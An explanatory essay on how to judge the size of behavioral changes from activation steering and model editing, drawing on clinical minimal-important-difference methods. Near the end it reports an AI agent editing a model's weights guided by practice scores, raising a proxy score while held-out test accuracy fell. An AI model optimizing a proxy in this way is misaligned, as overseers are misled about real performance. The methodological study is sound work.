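# How large a behavioral change should count as a successful steering or editing intervention on a language model

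## How steering and editing are done, and what is scored as success

Activation steering and model editing change a large language model's behavior without retraining it. In activation steering, researchers add a vector to the model's internal activations, or otherwise alter them, while the model runs, leaving its weights unchanged. In model editing, they change some of the weights or attach a small module so that the model gives a new answer on a chosen fact and behaves as before on everything else. People use these techniques to make a model less sycophantic (less ready to agree with whatever the user believes), correct an outdated fact, or keep its replies in one language. Researchers also use them to locate facts and concepts in the network.

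Papers on steering or editing typically report that a score moved in the intended direction and conclude that the intervention works. They often don't say how far the score must move for that conclusion to be useful. Researchers in medicine and psychology have debated the same problem for decades, since a drug can lower a pain score by an amount no patient would notice. Much of their answer also applies to language models.

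### Adding a vector to the activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model represents it as a long list of numbers called an activation. Steering changes these activations partway through the stack. After the last layer, the model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

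Much later work starts from a recipe called contrastive activation addition (CAA). Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tested it on seven behaviors in Llama 2 Chat, an open chat model from Meta. They began with multiple-choice questions on which one option shows the behavior and the other shows its opposite. One question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang; "yes" shows corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction. From each question they made two prompts, identical except for the answer letter at the end, and recorded the activation at that letter in some layer $L$. The steering vector is the average difference:

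$$v_L = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-)\in D}\left[a_L(p,c_+) - a_L(p,c_-)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of examples, $p$ is a question, $c_+$ and $c_-$ are the letters of the matching and the opposite answer, and $a_L$ is the activation. The two prompts in a pair share everything but the letter, so most of what has nothing to do with the behavior cancels out. At run time one adds a multiple of the vector to the activation $h_L$ at one layer, at every token position after the user's prompt:

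$$h'_L = h_L + \alpha v_L$$

A positive multiplier $\alpha$ should strengthen the behavior and a negative one should weaken it.

Panickssery and colleagues tested every layer with multipliers of −1 and 1 on 50 held-out questions, and chose layer 13 for the smaller model because the effect peaked there. Their multiple-choice results come from the same 50 questions, which probably makes the effect look slightly larger than it is. Large multipliers degrade the text, which limits how high they can be set. Multipliers are also hard to compare across models. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, rescaled every vector to length one and still used strengths from 1 to 8 on Llama models and from 10 to 80 on Qwen models. The multiplier alone therefore doesn't show how much the behavior changed. Some newer methods don't move the activation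 in a straight line. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, push it along a curved path fitted to the data, but the resulting change in behavior still has to be scored.

### Rewriting a fact in the weights

Model editors usually treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats one weight matrix in a middle layer as a memory that maps a key vector for the subject to a value vector carrying what the model has learned about it. ROME computes the key $k_*$ by averaging activations at the last token of the subject's name over a batch of short texts. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model produce the new object, say Paris. Last, it replaces the matrix $W$ with a matrix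 $\hat W$ that satisfies $\hat W k_* = v_*$ and disturbs the other stored associations as little as possible. ROME's successor MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. Other editors fine-tune the model on the new fact or train an auxiliary network to propose the weight changes. In its classification of editors, *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives MEND as the usual example of the auxiliary-network approach.

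### The proxy scores

Evaluators cannot measure a model's corrigibility directly, so they measure a proxy score that should change when the behavior does.

The **logit difference** is the logit of the answer that matches the behavior minus the logit of the answer that does not. If the matching answer has a logit of 2.0 and the other answer has 3.0, the difference is −1.0. If steering changes the logits to 2.6 and 2.9, the difference becomes −0.3. The effect is +0.7, but the model still prefers the other answer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) defines steering effect size as this change in logit difference, measured for each prompt. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) summarizes the results for many multipliers as "steerability", the slope of a line fitted to the mean logit differences. A negative slope means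 the vector has the opposite of the intended effect, and a high positive slope means it is effective, but the definition does not specify how high the slope must be.

Logits are an awkward unit for judging the size of a change because the same gain in logits can mean different gains in probability. If the two letters are the only candidates, the move from −1.0 to −0.3 raises the probability of the matching answer from 27% to 43%, but the same gain of 0.7 starting from −5.0 raises it only from 0.7% to 1.3%. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* favors logits because they probably follow the activations more linearly than probabilities do. That is a good reason to use them for studying the mechanism, but a weaker one for predicting what the model will do.

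The **probability of the behavior-matching answer**, averaged over questions, avoids part of this trouble. Suppose steering raises that probability on three questions from 0.40, 0.55 and 0.30 to 0.46, 0.60 and 0.35. The average rises about five percentage points, from 0.42 to 0.47, but the model's preferred answer doesn't change on any of them. Published shifts can be far larger. Panickssery and colleagues raised the average probability for corrigibility from 0.57 to 0.83 on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

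A **judge score** comes from a second language model that reads each free-text reply and rates how strongly it shows the behavior. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate replies from 1 to 10, and Raval and colleagues used a scale of 0 to 100. Different effects can produce the same change in the mean. If the mean over 50 replies rises from 3.2 to 3.7, half the replies may have gained one point each, or five may have gained five points each while the other 45 didn't change. A judge can also give scores outside the scale. Several of the averages in the CAA results are below 1, so GPT-4 must have given some zeros on a scale that nominally starts at 1.

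The **rate of a behavior in free text** is the share of replies that show it. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply as a success for added steering only when it shows the target behavior and is coherent. If 40 of 100 replies show the behavior and 10 of those 40 are gibberish, the rate under this rule is 30%. If the unsteered model already reaches 22%, steering has added eight percentage points. Evaluators sometimes just count words when the target is a concrete topic, though no list of telltale words exists for corrigibility. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that measured steering toward weddings by the frequency of words such as "bride" and "honeymoon".

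Of these measures, the free-text rate is closest to what a user would see, and success on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to it. Pres and colleagues found a case in which a corrigibility vector made Llama 2 authorize a change of tone when they posed the request as a multiple-choice question, but not when they posed it as an open question.

### The rules for calling a result a success

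A score needs a rule that turns it into a verdict. Several are in use, and they let very different things through.

The loosest rule counts an intervention as a success if the mean score moves in the intended direction. Panickssery and colleagues state that adding their vectors increased the behavior and subtracting them reduced it, as rated by GPT-4, in all seven categories. But in one of their tables for the 7-billion-parameter model, with multipliers of 1 and −1, refusal is rated 4.62 without steering, 4.62 with the vector added and 4.60 with it subtracted. With 50 prompts, the mean falls by 0.02 if one reply scores one point lower. In the same table, myopic reward, a preference for a smaller payoff now over a larger one later, rises from 1.65 to 4.38 when the vector is added. Under a rule based only on direction, the drop of 0.02 and the rise of 2.73 count equally as successes. Steering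 can also move the mean the wrong way. On multiple-choice questions with the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the sycophancy vector lowered the sycophancy score from 0.63 to 0.60. And the mean can rise even when steering has the opposite of its intended effect on many individual prompts, which are called anti-steerable.

A stricter-sounding rule requires a confidence interval that excludes zero. Unlike the first rule, this guards against a lucky sample of prompts. But the effect only has to be large enough to detect, and with enough prompts almost any effect is. Editing papers often test on thousands of facts, so their intervals tend to be narrow. In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records, and the intervals around the success rates extend one percentage point or less to either side.

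#### More probable than the old answer

Model editing has a rule of its own, which comes from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues built for the ROME paper around false statements for a model to adopt. Write $o^*$ for the new object and $o^c$ for the true one. An edit is effective when

$$P(o^*) > P(o^c)$$

and the efficacy score is the share of edits that pass. Say that after an edit the model gives Paris a probability of 0.051, Seattle 0.050 and some third city 0.60. The edit counts in full, exactly as it would with Paris at 0.99, although the model will most likely name the third city. The rule also has a floor well above zero: GPT-2 XL passes on 22.2% of the records before anyone has edited it. In the MEMIT paper Meng and colleagues were candid about this, and introduced the criterion as the one that applies "at a superficial level".

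The ROME paper reports the mean gap between the two probabilities alongside the success rate, and the better method at carrying a new fact over to other wordings can depend on which measure is used. On rephrased prompts, MEND succeeds in 65.4% of cases, with a mean gap of 12.2 percentage points. A constrained form of fine-tuning succeeds in only 48.7%, but its mean gap is 28.9 points.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) still used this rule in *HiEdit*, scoring Llama 3 8B after 8,000 consecutive edits. They also thought the rule was too lenient, and rescored the main competing methods by whether the new answer was the model's top choice.

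| Method | New answer more probable than old (%) | New answer is the top choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 7.20 | 1.01 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.24 | 0.29 |
| ROME | 59.26 | 1.78 |
| AlphaEdit | 73.06 | 11.64 |
| RLEdit | 66.35 | 27.93 |
| HiEdit | 66.53 | 31.66 |

AlphaEdit leads in the first column but trails both RLEdit and HiEdit in the second. Fine-tuning drops below the unedited model. ROME was designed for one edit at a time, so its collapse over 8,000 edits is expected, but it surprisingly still scores 59% under the usual rule. Even a top-choice rule covers only the edited question. In tests by Ye and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, ROME scores 100% for efficacy but 55 out of 100 for factuality when a question needs the new fact as one step in a chain.

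#### Better than a rival

The HiEdit comparison also illustrates a fourth rule, under which a method succeeds by beating another method. HiEdit's 66.53 ranks above RLEdit's 66.35. The difference comes to some 14 facts out of 8,000, and no interval accompanies it. (On a second model, Gemma 2 9B, the lead was 64.06 to 55.51, which is another matter.)

The rule is even easier to meet when the rival method is weak. Raval and colleagues compared their curved steering with ordinary straight-line steering on Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. Straight-line steering raised the probability of the matching answer by between 0.6 and 2.9 points on four behaviors, and they called these shifts minimal. On wealth-seeking, the curved method beat straight-line steering by 6.7 points to 2.3, but it is hard to say whether 6.7 points is also minimal. Their list of the method's larger changes on this model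 includes 93.4 points (for corrigibility), 25.4 and 14.9, but not 6.7. They evidently had some sense of how much is enough, but readers have to guess where that threshold lies between 2.9 and 14.9 points.

#### Past a fixed cut-off

Kang and colleagues use a more explicit threshold. When they steer a model to answer English prompts in another language, they count a reply as a success only if a language classifier assigns the target language a probability above 95%. This cutoff is still a convention, since replies at 94% and 96% may look the same to someone who speaks the language. Because a reply can be fluent in the target language but irrelevant to the question, they score relevance separately and combine the two measures.

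The cut-off applies to single replies, so it doesn't establish what share of replies must pass for steering to count as controlling the language. For conciseness, the same paper uses a sliding score, the fraction by which steering shortens the reply. Cutting 300 tokens to 270 scores 0.10, and cutting them to 30 scores 0.90. Any shortening scores above zero, so this measure doesn't establish how much shortening is enough.

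### Significance against importance

A result is statistically significant when chance alone would seldom produce one so far from zero. It is practically important when it is large enough to matter to someone. The two come apart because significance depends on the number of prompts. If the change from prompt to prompt has a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error of the mean change over $n$ prompts is

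$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the mean. Imagine that steering raises the probability of the matching answer by half a percentage point on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Over 10,000 prompts the standard error is 0.1 points and the interval runs from 0.3 to 0.7. That is five standard errors from zero, overwhelmingly significant, for a shift that no user of the model would ever detect. Over 50 prompts the same shift would have an interval from −2.3 to 3.3 and would count as no result at all.

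A large effect can also be mistaken for a failure. Suppose a vector adds 10 points on average, but its effect varies widely across prompts, with a standard deviation of 40 points. On 50 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.1 to 21.1. The vector fails by the usual rule because the interval includes zero, though its effect could be one of the larger ones in the field.

The MEMIT paper reports a half-point shift. When Meng and colleagues used MEND to make 10,000 edits at once to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model, the efficacy score rose from 15.2% to 15.7%. The published intervals of ±0.7 points overlap, but both scores come from the same facts, so a fact-by-fact comparison can detect much smaller differences than the separate intervals suggest. If 100 facts had switched to the new answer and 50 had switched away from it, the net gain would be the same half point, and it would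 lie about four standard errors from zero. Meng and colleagues described MEND's effect at this scale as negligible, and they were right whether or not the gain was statistically significant.

Their remark depends on an unstated idea of how much change would have been worth having. Statisticians call the smallest change that would matter for the stated purpose the smallest effect size of interest, or SESOI. Researchers have to fix it before they see the results, because afterwards it is too easy to choose a threshold just below the effect they found. Pres and colleagues similarly urge researchers to state what properties a steered model's output must have before anyone claims success or failure, but a SESOI also specifies how large the change must be.

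How large a change must be to count as success depends on the purpose, so one behavior can have several thresholds. A company that wants its support bot to answer in German may need 99 replies out of 100 in German, but might be satisfied with a ten-point fall in sycophantic replies. Meng and colleagues present ROME as a tool for understanding how models store facts, not as a practical method for changing models on a large scale. A small shift can be good evidence for a claim about storage if it appears when one alters a particular layer and not when one alters others. A larger shift is needed to claim that we can control refusal than to claim that a direction has something to do with refusal.

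Suppose a team needs a gain of at least five points before steering is worth the effort. The 10,000-prompt study shows that the gain is too small, because its whole interval, 0.3 to 0.7, is far below five. The 50-prompt study with the uneven vector doesn't settle the question, because the true shift could be zero or four times what the team needs.

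## When the score moves but the behavior does not

A team that requires a gain of at least five points also has to choose which score to use. On some commonly used scores, an intervention can reach nearly 100% while the model still gives wrong answers. A threshold on such a score passes bad interventions no matter how carefully the team sets it, and it can reject better ones.

### Near-perfect edits and wrong answers

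The clearest example comes from *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which tested six editing methods on the open models Llama 2 7B Chat, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The researchers used CounterFact, ZsRE (an older set of factual questions) and their own benchmark, QAEdit, which holds 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets. From QAEdit, they kept only the questions that each model had got wrong before editing. They made each edit on a fresh copy of the model, which is the easiest condition for an editing method.

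They then scored the edits in two ways. Average success was about 96% on every dataset under the evaluation that editing papers normally use, but under ordinary question answering it was 43.8% on ZsRE, 55.7% on CounterFact and 38.9% on QAEdit. (The paper's abstract gives 38.5% for QAEdit, which is the average for Llama 2 alone.) The gap was widest for GRACE, a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores its edits in a separate lookup table. On CounterFact, GRACE scored at least 99.8% on all three models under the editing evaluation and about 1% under question answering.

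A threshold on the first score would be a poor way to judge these methods. With Mistral on ZsRE, GRACE would pass a 90% threshold with a score of 99.5%, and ROME would fail with 75.7%. But in question answering, ROME gets 60.8% right and GRACE gets 3.5%.

Yang and colleagues traced the gap to four parts of the evaluation:

- **Input.** The editing evaluation repeats the question exactly as the editor used it, with nothing around it. Question answering puts a task instruction in front.
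- **Generation.** The editing evaluation uses teacher forcing, explained below. In question answering the model writes its own reply.
- **Length.** The editing evaluation cuts the output at the length of the target answer. In question answering the model has to stop by itself.
- **Metric.** The editing evaluation counts the share of matching tokens. In question answering a second language model judges whether the whole answer is right.

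#### Teacher forcing, step by step

Teacher forcing began as a training technique. One QAEdit question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", and the target answer is "Horacio Coppola". Suppose the model splits that name into four tokens: Hor, acio, Copp, ola. When a model writes freely, it picks one token at a time and adds each to the text before picking the next. If it begins with "Walter", it continues from there and gives a wrong answer.

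Under teacher forcing, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes it, the evaluator joins the question and the correct answer into one input and runs the model over it once. At each position the evaluator reads off which token the model would have put next. The mistaken "Walter" costs one token out of four. At the second position the model already has "Hor" in front of it, because the evaluator supplied it, and "acio" is then an easy guess. If the model also gets "Copp" and "ola", it scores 75% on a question it would have answered wrongly. In symbols, for a question $x$ and a target of $m$ tokens $y^*_1,\dots,y^*_m$,

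$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_{y} P(y \mid x,\, y^*_1,\dots,y^*_{i-1}) = y^*_i\right]$$

In free generation, the model's own earlier tokens take the place of $y^*_1,\dots,y^*_{i-1}$, so one early error can ruin everything after it.

Teacher forcing also gives the unedited model a high starting point. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, measured an unedited Llama 3 8B on 1,000 new ZsRE answers. It scored 45.7% with teacher forcing and 18.1% when it had to write the exact answer itself.

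#### Where the points go

Yang and colleagues also varied the four parts separately, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 QAEdit questions. Their results can be arranged so that each row keeps the changes from the rows above. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and WISE stores edits in a side memory.

| Evaluation (% success) | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, target length, token match | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
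| Model writes its own tokens | 100.0 | 96.7 | 92.9 | 99.6 | 76.5 |
| Language model judges the answer | 100.0 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 99.2 | 70.0 |
| Reply runs until the model stops | 20.2 | 47.8 | 46.1 | 30.1 | 4.6 |
| Task instruction before the question | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

Most of the drop in score comes in the fourth row, where replies are no longer cut at the target's length. Dropping teacher forcing but still cutting replies at that length therefore leaves most of the inflation in place. The instruction in the last row helps most of the models finish their answers, but with it GRACE no longer matches the question to its stored edit.

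How much the extra text matters depends on the use. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. A chatbot would show all the repetition, but a product that displays only the first few words would hide it, so the third row is the fairer measure for that product. Other replies gave the correct answer and then added false statements, which are harder to excuse than repetition.

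In practice, people also correct models repeatedly. After 1,000 successive edits, average success in question answering was 9.3% across all methods and models. Most of that average comes from FT-M, which scored 40.5%, while the other five methods averaged about 3%.

### The same answer with and without "not"

Even a model that writes the new answer freely may have learned only to produce a certain word after a certain name. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested for this with nine editing methods and four datasets, making 2,000 edits each time. One edit changed the mother language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They then checked whether the edited model still continued "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

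The edited model usually gave the new answer even when the prompt was negated. After editing with MEMIT, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to 98.2% of ordinary CounterFact prompts and 69.4% of negated ones. On ZsRE, it did so for 95.5% and 87.0%. On WikiCounterfact, one of the four datasets, the same model gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of negated prompts across the nine editing methods, so Liu and colleagues go too far when they write that every method collapses on every dataset.

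Language models can also mishandle "not" with facts they learned in training, so some of these errors may be unrelated to editing. The results of a reversed test are harder to explain this way. Liu and colleagues edited in the statement that the language is *not* English and then asked what it is. On CounterFact, the model edited with MEMIT answered with the word the edit had negated in 81.5% of cases.

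They also turned each edited fact into a statement and asked the model whether it was true or false. Qwen 2.5 7B, edited with MEMIT, produced the new CounterFact answer 93.4% of the time but judged the matching statement true only 37.3% of the time, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Gu and colleagues found a similar split with multiple-choice questions. After 1,000 edits with a method called RLEdit, Llama 3 8B wrote the exact new answer in 72.5% of cases, up from 18.1%. When the options included both the old and new answers, it chose the new one in 41.9% of cases, up from 33.7%. AlphaEdit did far better, at 79.4%. Gu and colleagues conclude that RLEdit leaves the old memory in place. Even if they are right, someone who asks the model only open questions would get the new answer most of the time. Whether to judge the edit by the 54-point gain or the 8-point gain depends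 on how people will use the model.

### What editing papers measure now

Several 2026 papers score edits differently from earlier work. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, let models write freely and had a larger model judge the meaning of each answer. After a full sequence of ZsRE edits to Llama 3.1 8B with AlphaEdit, the model gave the new answer for 69.5% of the edited questions but correctly answered only 8.6% of the questions that required using the new fact. On a model that reasons at length before answering, AlphaEdit succeeded on 43% of single edits, the best result of any weight editor they tried. The edit often produced the right next token, but the model then returned to the old fact as it reasoned.

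Ye and colleagues likewise have a judge read the model's output and score it from 0 to 5. A reply that states the new fact and then takes it back gets 0. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) counts an edit as successful only if the complete target appears, because some edited models produce only one word of a name. However, *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) still measures efficacy by how probability shifts between the old and new answers, much as HiEdit does in its main results.

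*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) reports teacher-forced and free-generation scores side by side. The gap between them varies too much for a simple discount to correct the older teacher-forced results. On facts from the MQuAKE dataset, AlphaEdit's score drops from 91.2% with teacher forcing to 60.4% without it on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 98.6% to 20.1% on Qwen 2.5 7B. On reworded questions, its free-generation score is slightly higher than its teacher-forced one. The ranking of methods can also change. On Qwen, AlphaEdit leads the paper's own method, GLIME, by 98.6% to 95.8% with teacher forcing but trails it by 20.1% to 77.2% without.

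### One steering vector, six answer keys

A steering vector can raise a multiple-choice score by making the model favor an answer letter, without changing the behavior being tested. Researchers often build the vector from activations at the answer letter or just before it. If the desired answer was always C, the vector may promote writing "C" as well as the behavior, and a test in which the desired answer is also always C can't separate the two effects.

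Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, separated them by keeping each vector fixed and changing the answer key. They used NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviors as taboo, normal or expected depending on the setting. For example, cooking food on a boat is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. They built CAA vectors on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the key A = taboo, B = normal, C = expected. Then they tested the same vectors on held-out items under all six ways of assigning the letters to the labels.

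The score is the change in the target answer's log-likelihood minus the change in the log-likelihood of the answer the vector should push away from. The effect is this score minus the score for a random-direction control, a vector of equal size with no intended meaning. Under the original key the effect was 4.63, which multiplies the odds of the target answer over the other answer by about 100.

| Meaning of A / B / C | Shift toward the intended meaning | Shift toward the original letter |
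|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 2.18 | 4.13 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 0.56 | 3.56 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 0.02 | 3.19 |
| expected / taboo / normal | −0.33 | 3.00 |
| normal / expected / taboo | −0.97 | 3.07 |

The vector still pushes the model toward the original letter under every reassignment, but its push toward the meaning mostly disappears, and turns negative in the two keys where no label keeps its old letter. A lab with a demanding threshold of, say, 3.0 would have passed this vector comfortably on the original test and failed it under any other key.

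Gao and colleagues also found that a component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length accounts for 96.3% of the letter effect. When they built the vector from activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had read the answer options, the letter effect fell by 98.3%. The effect on meaning, already small, fell too, so this didn't yield a cleaner vector.

Multiple-choice steering doesn't always fail this way. In a fuller test that also varied the symbols and the order of the options, Qwen followed meaning more than letters. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgments about actions, the average shift toward the intended meaning was positive under all five new keys. But nobody could have told from the original score alone whether the model was following meaning or letters.

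### What the steered models wrote

Gao and colleagues then tested free-text replies, switching to the published CAA vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy and to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. Three language models rated each of 918 replies from 0 to 10, and the researchers used the median rating. For refusal, 0 meant that the model gave real help and 10 meant that it explicitly withheld help.

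In free text, hallucination rose by 1.60 points (95% interval 0.84 to 2.44) and sycophancy by 1.11 (0.57 to 1.75), while refusal showed no gain (−0.13, interval −0.54 to 0.18). On multiple-choice questions, the refusal and hallucination vectors had almost identical effects, each raising the log-likelihood margin by about 3.3 on average over the two models. No multiple-choice threshold could therefore have separated the vector that changed the replies from the one that didn't. Sycophancy had a multiple-choice change of −0.48 despite its clear rise in free text.

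The averages combine two models that responded differently. Hallucination rose by 2.72 points on the larger model and by 0.29 on the smaller one, with an interval that includes zero for the smaller model. Most of the sycophancy gain comes from the smaller model. The refusal result could partly reflect the prompts, since a judge has little change to detect if a model already refuses nearly everything, or nothing. But the CAA paper's own ratings of the 7-billion-parameter model also showed no rise in refusal.

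To check the judges, two people rated 180 replies on the same scale without knowing which came from steered models. One of the paper's authors, also unaware of the conditions, settled the 17 cases where the two ratings differed by three points or more. The final human scores correlated with the judges' scores at 0.93, and 82% were within one point of them. Humans and judges agreed on the direction of the effect in 10 of 12 combinations of model, behavior and steering strength. This agreement is good enough to trust the contrast between hallucination and refusal, but less reassuring for an effect of a few tenths of a point.

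### The case for cheap scores

Researchers have good reasons to use proxy scores. Computing a log-likelihood takes one pass through the model, while a free-text test requires generating a whole reply and having a judge read it. Log-likelihoods also show changes too small to alter any reply, which helps when comparing dozens of layers and intervention strengths on a few prompts.

Free-text scores can also be unreliable, because an exact-match rule marks a correct synonym wrong and a judge's verdict can depend on its instructions. In Gu and colleagues' tests, replacing exact match with a judge raised AlphaEdit's score from 78.0% to 84.4% and lowered RLEdit's from 72.5% to 58.9%.

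Researchers can use proxy scores to correct the problems those scores create, if they test more than one answer format. Gao and colleagues averaged vectors built under all six answer keys, rescaled the result to the original size, and measured its effect with log-likelihoods. The gain under the original letters fell from 4.62 to 1.26, but the gain when the model had to answer with the label itself, such as "taboo", rose from 2.85 to 3.91. Someone who tuned only on the original letters would have discarded the better vector.

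Judging an edit by the same score that guided the search for it can be unreliable. In *Edits Without Abilities*, Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 edit the weights of a small vision-language model, using practice scores as a guide. In most runs, the agent built a tool to predict how an edit would change the next token, which helped it find edits that worked. The tool could also be misleading, as when one edit for Arabic handwriting improved the teacher-forced score but made the model's written output worse.

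On visual math problems, about two thirds of the model's replies hit a 256-token limit, and these truncated replies were almost always wrong. The agent therefore made the model more concise. Accuracy on held-out practice problems rose by 4.3 percentage points, but that score mostly measured whether the model finished within the limit. On a private test of 246 harder questions, accuracy fell from 24.8% to 17.1%, a net loss of 19 correct answers.

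### Before a threshold goes on a score

How directly a score must measure behavior depends on the claim. Gao and colleagues match four claims about steering with the evidence each one needs. The last column adds their experimental results.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The target score moves | A larger shift than random-direction controls produce, under the original answer key | Yes, by 4.63 |
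| The shift follows the meaning | The same vector under new letters, symbols and option orders, plus tests of where the effect arises | Mostly no on NormBank, yes on Social Chemistry 101 |
| Steering responds to context | Matched cases in which a detail changes the right answer | No |
| Steering changes what the model writes | Free text, scored separately from multiple choice | Yes for hallucination and sycophancy, no for refusal |

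For the third claim, they checked whether steering helped the model tell apart contexts such as the chef's and the engineer's. With the original letters, the steered model ranked such pairs correctly 1.5 percentage points less often than it did with random vectors. That makes sense, because the same vector pushes both contexts in the same direction.

A researcher who claims only that a direction affects an answer score can set a threshold on that score. To claim control over behavior, the researcher must also use an evaluation that doesn't supply the first tokens of the answer, its length, or anything else a user wouldn't provide. The result should hold when the answer letters or wording change but the meaning doesn't, and it should reverse when the meaning reverses. The researcher also needs a baseline score from the unedited model or a random vector, because a score of 50% means little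 when an unedited model gets 45.7%.

The score should also rank interventions in roughly the same order as the model's behavior in use would. Researchers can check this before they fix the threshold by scoring a modest sample of interventions both with that score and on free text. If the two rankings disagree, as they did for GRACE and ROME, researchers should set the threshold on the free-text score. They can still use the other score, which is easier to compute, to search for interventions.

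## Thresholds from measurement noise and natural variation

Once a team has a score that tracks the behavior, it must decide how far the score has to move. The quickest way is to measure how much the score varies without the intervention and require a change that stands out against that variation. Clinical researchers call such thresholds distribution-based because they come from the distribution of the scores alone. They are popular, partly because they are easy to compute and need no other data. *Distribution- and anchor-based methods to determine the minimally important difference* (Ousmen, Touraine and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 46 studies that estimated the smallest important change on questionnaires for cancer patients. Forty of them used a distribution-based method, usually alongside another kind.

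### Standard deviations and measurement error

The simplest method sets the threshold at a fraction of the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Of those 40 studies, 36 used half the SD of patients' scores at the start, 25 used 0.3 SD and 12 used 0.2 SD. Many reported more than one of these thresholds. The fractions 0.2 and 0.5 match the psychologist Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb that a difference of 0.2 SD is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

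There is also some evidence for a threshold of half an SD. Norman and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of health questionnaires and found that, with few exceptions, the smallest important change was close to half an SD. But those studies concern patients reporting on their own health, and there is no particular reason to expect the finding to hold for a judge model's ratings of sycophancy.

A second method starts from measurement error. If patients whose health hasn't changed fill in the same questionnaire twice, their scores will still differ a little. Reliability, $r$, is the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between patients, so $1 - r$ is the share that comes from error. The standard error of measurement (SEM) converts this share into points on the scale:

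$$SEM = SD\sqrt{1-r}$$

To observe a change, one has to measure twice. Both measurements contain error, so the typical error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times the SEM. If nothing has really changed, 95% of the observed differences will lie within 1.96 times that amount, which gives the minimal detectable change (MDC):

$$MDC = 1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times SEM$$

*Minimal changes in health status questionnaires* (de Vet, Terwee and colleagues, 2006) gives these formulas and notes that one SEM equals half an SD when the reliability is 0.75. Agreement between the two methods is therefore weak support for either.

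Kawahara, Taira and colleagues (2022), in *Minimal important differences of EORTC QLQ-C30 for metastatic breast cancer patients*, applied several of these methods to 154 patients' ratings of their overall quality of life. The middle column below gives their results, with the MDC calculated from their SEM. The last column gives the corresponding thresholds for a hypothetical steering test in which a judge model's scores for replies have an SD of 20 and a repeat-scoring reliability of 0.8. Both scales run from 0 to 100.

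| Threshold | Patients' quality of life (points) | Imagined judge score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 SD | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| SEM | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| MDC for one person or reply | 25.8 | 24.8 |

The largest threshold is about six times the smallest. A steering vector that raises the judge score by 9.5 points exceeds the 0.2 SD and SEM thresholds but not the other two.

Kawahara and colleagues also compared patients who had improved slightly, mostly by their own account, with stable patients. The improved patients had gained 9 points more. On this scale, half an SD and the SEM were both close to 9 points, and 0.2 SD was about half that. But on the questionnaire's scale for work and hobbies, the difference was 15 points, larger than both half an SD (13.7) and the SEM (11.6).

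### One reply or the mean of many

The MDC of 24.8 points in the imagined test applies to a single prompt. If the judge gives the unsteered reply 40 and the steered one 60, the difference could easily be noise. Averaging over many prompts partly cancels the errors. Clinical researchers account for the same effect in groups of patients by dividing the threshold for one person by the square root of the number of people. *Cross-cultural translation and measurement properties of the Polish version* does this for a knee questionnaire with 72 patients. For an average over 400 prompts, the threshold is 24.8/20, or about 1.2 points.

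On the headache questionnaire tested in *Measuring health-related quality of life in chronic headache*, an improvement has to exceed 15 to 21 points, depending on the subscale, to be distinguished from measurement error in one patient, but only 3 to 5 points in a group.

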